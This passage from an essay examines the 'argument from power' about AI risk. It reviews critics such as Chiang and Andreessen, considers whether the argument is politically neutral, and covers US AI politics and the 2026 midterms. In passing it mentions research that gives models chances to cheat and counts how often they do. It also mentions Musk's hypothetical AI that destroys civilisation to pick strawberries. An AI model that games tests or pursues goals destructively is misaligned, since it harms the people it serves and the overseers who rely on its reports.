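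This criticism applies less to the argument from power than to longtermism, because the argument from power doesn't rely on posthumans, space travel or trillions of future people. Its history can't refute it either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent correlation, and statisticians still use correlation because it works. A history of prejudice is a good reason to ask what somebody means by "intelligence" or "human values", but the answer depends on how they use the words.

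Gebru and Torres's strongest argument against building AGI doesn't depend on anyone's motives or on any link to eugenics. In their paper's abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reproduces, they argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose, but nobody can properly test an undefined system like AGI for safety. Engineers know what load a bridge has to carry, for example, but nobody can list everything people might ask a general-purpose system to do. This also makes alignment difficult, because researchers would have to show that a system's values will hold up in situations nobody has thought of.

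### Chiang and Andreessen on motives

*Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (Chiang, 2017) explains the fear of AI psychologically. Elon Musk had described an AI that picks strawberries and, to pick more of them, destroys civilisation and covers the planet in strawberry fields. Chiang, a science fiction writer, replies that this AI grows exponentially and wipes out its competitors, as every technology start-up wishes it could. He thinks billionaires expect AI to stop at nothing because they stopped at nothing themselves. He doesn't accuse them of lying, since Mark Zuckerberg had plenty to gain by distracting people from what Facebook did with their data, yet was fairly relaxed about AI.

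The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answers in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (Slate Star Codex, 2018) that this kind of reasoning could dismiss anything. Hollywood has a problem with sexual harassment and film stars campaign against global warming, but that doesn't mean the stars imagined the warming out of guilt. He also disputes the history, because Bostrom in Oxford and Yudkowsky, who he thinks was in Chicago, worried about AI before the billionaires did. Some of his readers thought he had missed the point, because they took the essay he was answering as a warning about capitalism, not an argument that AI is safe.

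Chiang makes one argument about AI itself, which is that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could be a ruthless strawberry picker, but could as easily be a kindly genie or a mathematician who spends all its time on abstract proofs. That is a fair objection to anyone who is sure of catastrophe, but it supports the Difference step, because if a company might build any of the three, people have good reason to care which one it builds.

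The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen suspects a different motive. He is an accelerationist, meaning he wants AI to develop as fast as possible. In "Why AI Will Save the World", a 2023 essay on the website of his firm, a16z, he borrows economists' story of Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaigned against alcohol and bootleggers got rich selling it illegally. He thinks people who sincerely worry about AI similarly provide cover for companies that want rules to keep competitors out. He recalls that after the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail", but the reforms left those banks bigger. He also calls AI risk a cult and says safety researchers "are paid to be doomers".

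Andreessen concedes that attacking people's motives isn't enough, so he also argues on the merits. He says that AI is mathematics and code, which people own and control, and that it can no more want to kill anyone than a toaster can. But the argument from power depends only on AI having stable dispositions, which a program can have without being alive. He also complains that nobody has offered a testable hypothesis. That was a reasonable complaint, and researchers can now partly address it by giving models chances to cheat and counting how often they do.

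He then comes close to accepting the first conclusion. He expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", and thinks that how people allow it to operate may matter more than anything ever has. His strongest argument draws on social media, where he saw governments and activists press companies to remove more and more speech. He expects a small, like-minded elite to do the same to AI in the name of alignment. This is a serious worry about whose values AI will have, but leaving AI alone wouldn't solve it, because whoever trains a model still influences its values. Andreessen's firm also invests in AI, so by his own test he may be a bootlegger too, though a financial interest doesn't refute his arguments or those of the people he criticises.

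### Where politics enters

People with very different politics could accept Capability, since it is a claim about what machines will be able to do. It doesn't require intelligence to be a single ability. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) contrasts researchers who see intelligence as one general ability with those who see many abilities, each suited to a particular setting. Pluralists can agree that AI will be better than people at tasks that matter. But they will probably look for danger in how specialised systems interact, and they will probably study AI in places such as courts.

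Still, politics can affect who believes the step. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* criticises people on the left for overlooking what very large models can do. The criticism is about how they weigh the evidence, so a socialist could accept it without giving up any socialist beliefs.

The Power step carries the first real risk of a hidden political commitment. Saying that "AI systems" will have power leaves out their owners, whom a socialist would name first. A libertarian may say that a company has no power over customers who are free to leave. Optimists and pessimists don't simply split over whether to worry about people or machines. In *Why They Disagree*, eight speakers on the optimistic side argued that the danger comes from people misusing AI rather than from AI acting for itself, while seven on the pessimistic side feared that a few organisations or states would use AI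 to control everyone else. A neutral version of the step would have to leave open whether an AI system holds power itself or adds to its owner's.

With that change, people with any of the four outlooks can accept the Difference step, though they would judge how people fare by different standards. A conservative might ask whether families and churches survive, and a libertarian might ask whether people can refuse. A socialist might ask who gets the wealth, and a liberal might ask whether people keep their rights. Each would expect a powerful system's values to affect the answer.

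Priority requires a political commitment because it is about who should spend money on what. A libertarian may welcome private research but object to funding it through taxes. A conservative who distrusts sudden change may prefer not to build the systems at all, while a socialist may first want to change who owns them. The argument is therefore close to politically neutral up to its first conclusion, but its second conclusion depends on a view about what governments and companies should do.

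### American politics in 2026

Americans' views on AI mostly didn't follow party lines in 2025, though they should have if the argument belonged to one party's ideology. In a Pew Research Center survey that June, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats said the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI rules, according to Ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), a Hebrew-language account of reporting by Politico.

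The main division in Washington in 2026 was over whether AI safety measures should be compulsory. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that Democrats then won both houses of Congress on 3 November. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before a model's release. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) points out that Trump can veto such laws and that his administration has opposed binding safety mandates.

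Both parties are divided over AI. Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes, and some want AI companies to operate under a federal charter, as banks do. On the right, Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) distinguishes the Tech Right, which wants one federal law to override state rules, from the populists in Trump's movement. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) defends data centres but argues that local communities should decide whether to have them, and opposes Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a national ban. Some bills on frontier AI, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, have supporters in both parties.

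The campaign money crossed party lines too. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each to Leading the Future, a network that opposes strict regulation and runs one group for Democrats and another for Republicans. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman gave another $25 million. Anthropic, which was preparing to go public, gave about $40 million to groups on the other side. Transformer's campaign finance tracker, which Gage cites, shows $44.4 million in midterm spending by supporters of regulation and $27.9 million by the Tech Right. Companies with a great deal to gain funded both campaigns, so a voter can't settle the question by asking who profits.

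Spending more didn't always win elections. Alex Bores, the safety campaigners' best-known candidate in New York, lost a Democratic primary in June although his supporters spent $19 million against his opponents' $8 million. In November, candidates backed by Tomorrow Together, a group that supports candidates who favour regulating AI and data centres, won all six races the group spent money on. But this was a very good year for Democrats, and some of those candidates might have won without the group's money.

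In an exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, caution that more voters named other issues, including corruption and the cost of living. Their caution is easier to trust because they write for the Center for AI Safety, which would benefit from a more dramatic reading. The poll also combined AI with data centres, so it doesn't separate voters worried about electricity bills from those worried about superintelligence. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres, but 21 of the restrictions that passed were in Ohio, and some only changed zoning or required approval.

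According to Ynet, the campaigners succeeded by turning an abstract fear of extinction into everyday worries about jobs, children and data centres. No Democratic election advertisement mentioned data centres between 2020 and 2024, but 659 did in the 2026 campaign. Voters with these worries may want AI companies to have less power without having any opinion about what an AI system values. If Democrats make AI regulation their cause when the new Congress meets in January 2027, more people may accept or reject the argument from power out of party loyalty. Pollsters could test this by asking separately about data centres, AI companies and the values of AI systems before and after January 2027, and comparing the answers by party.
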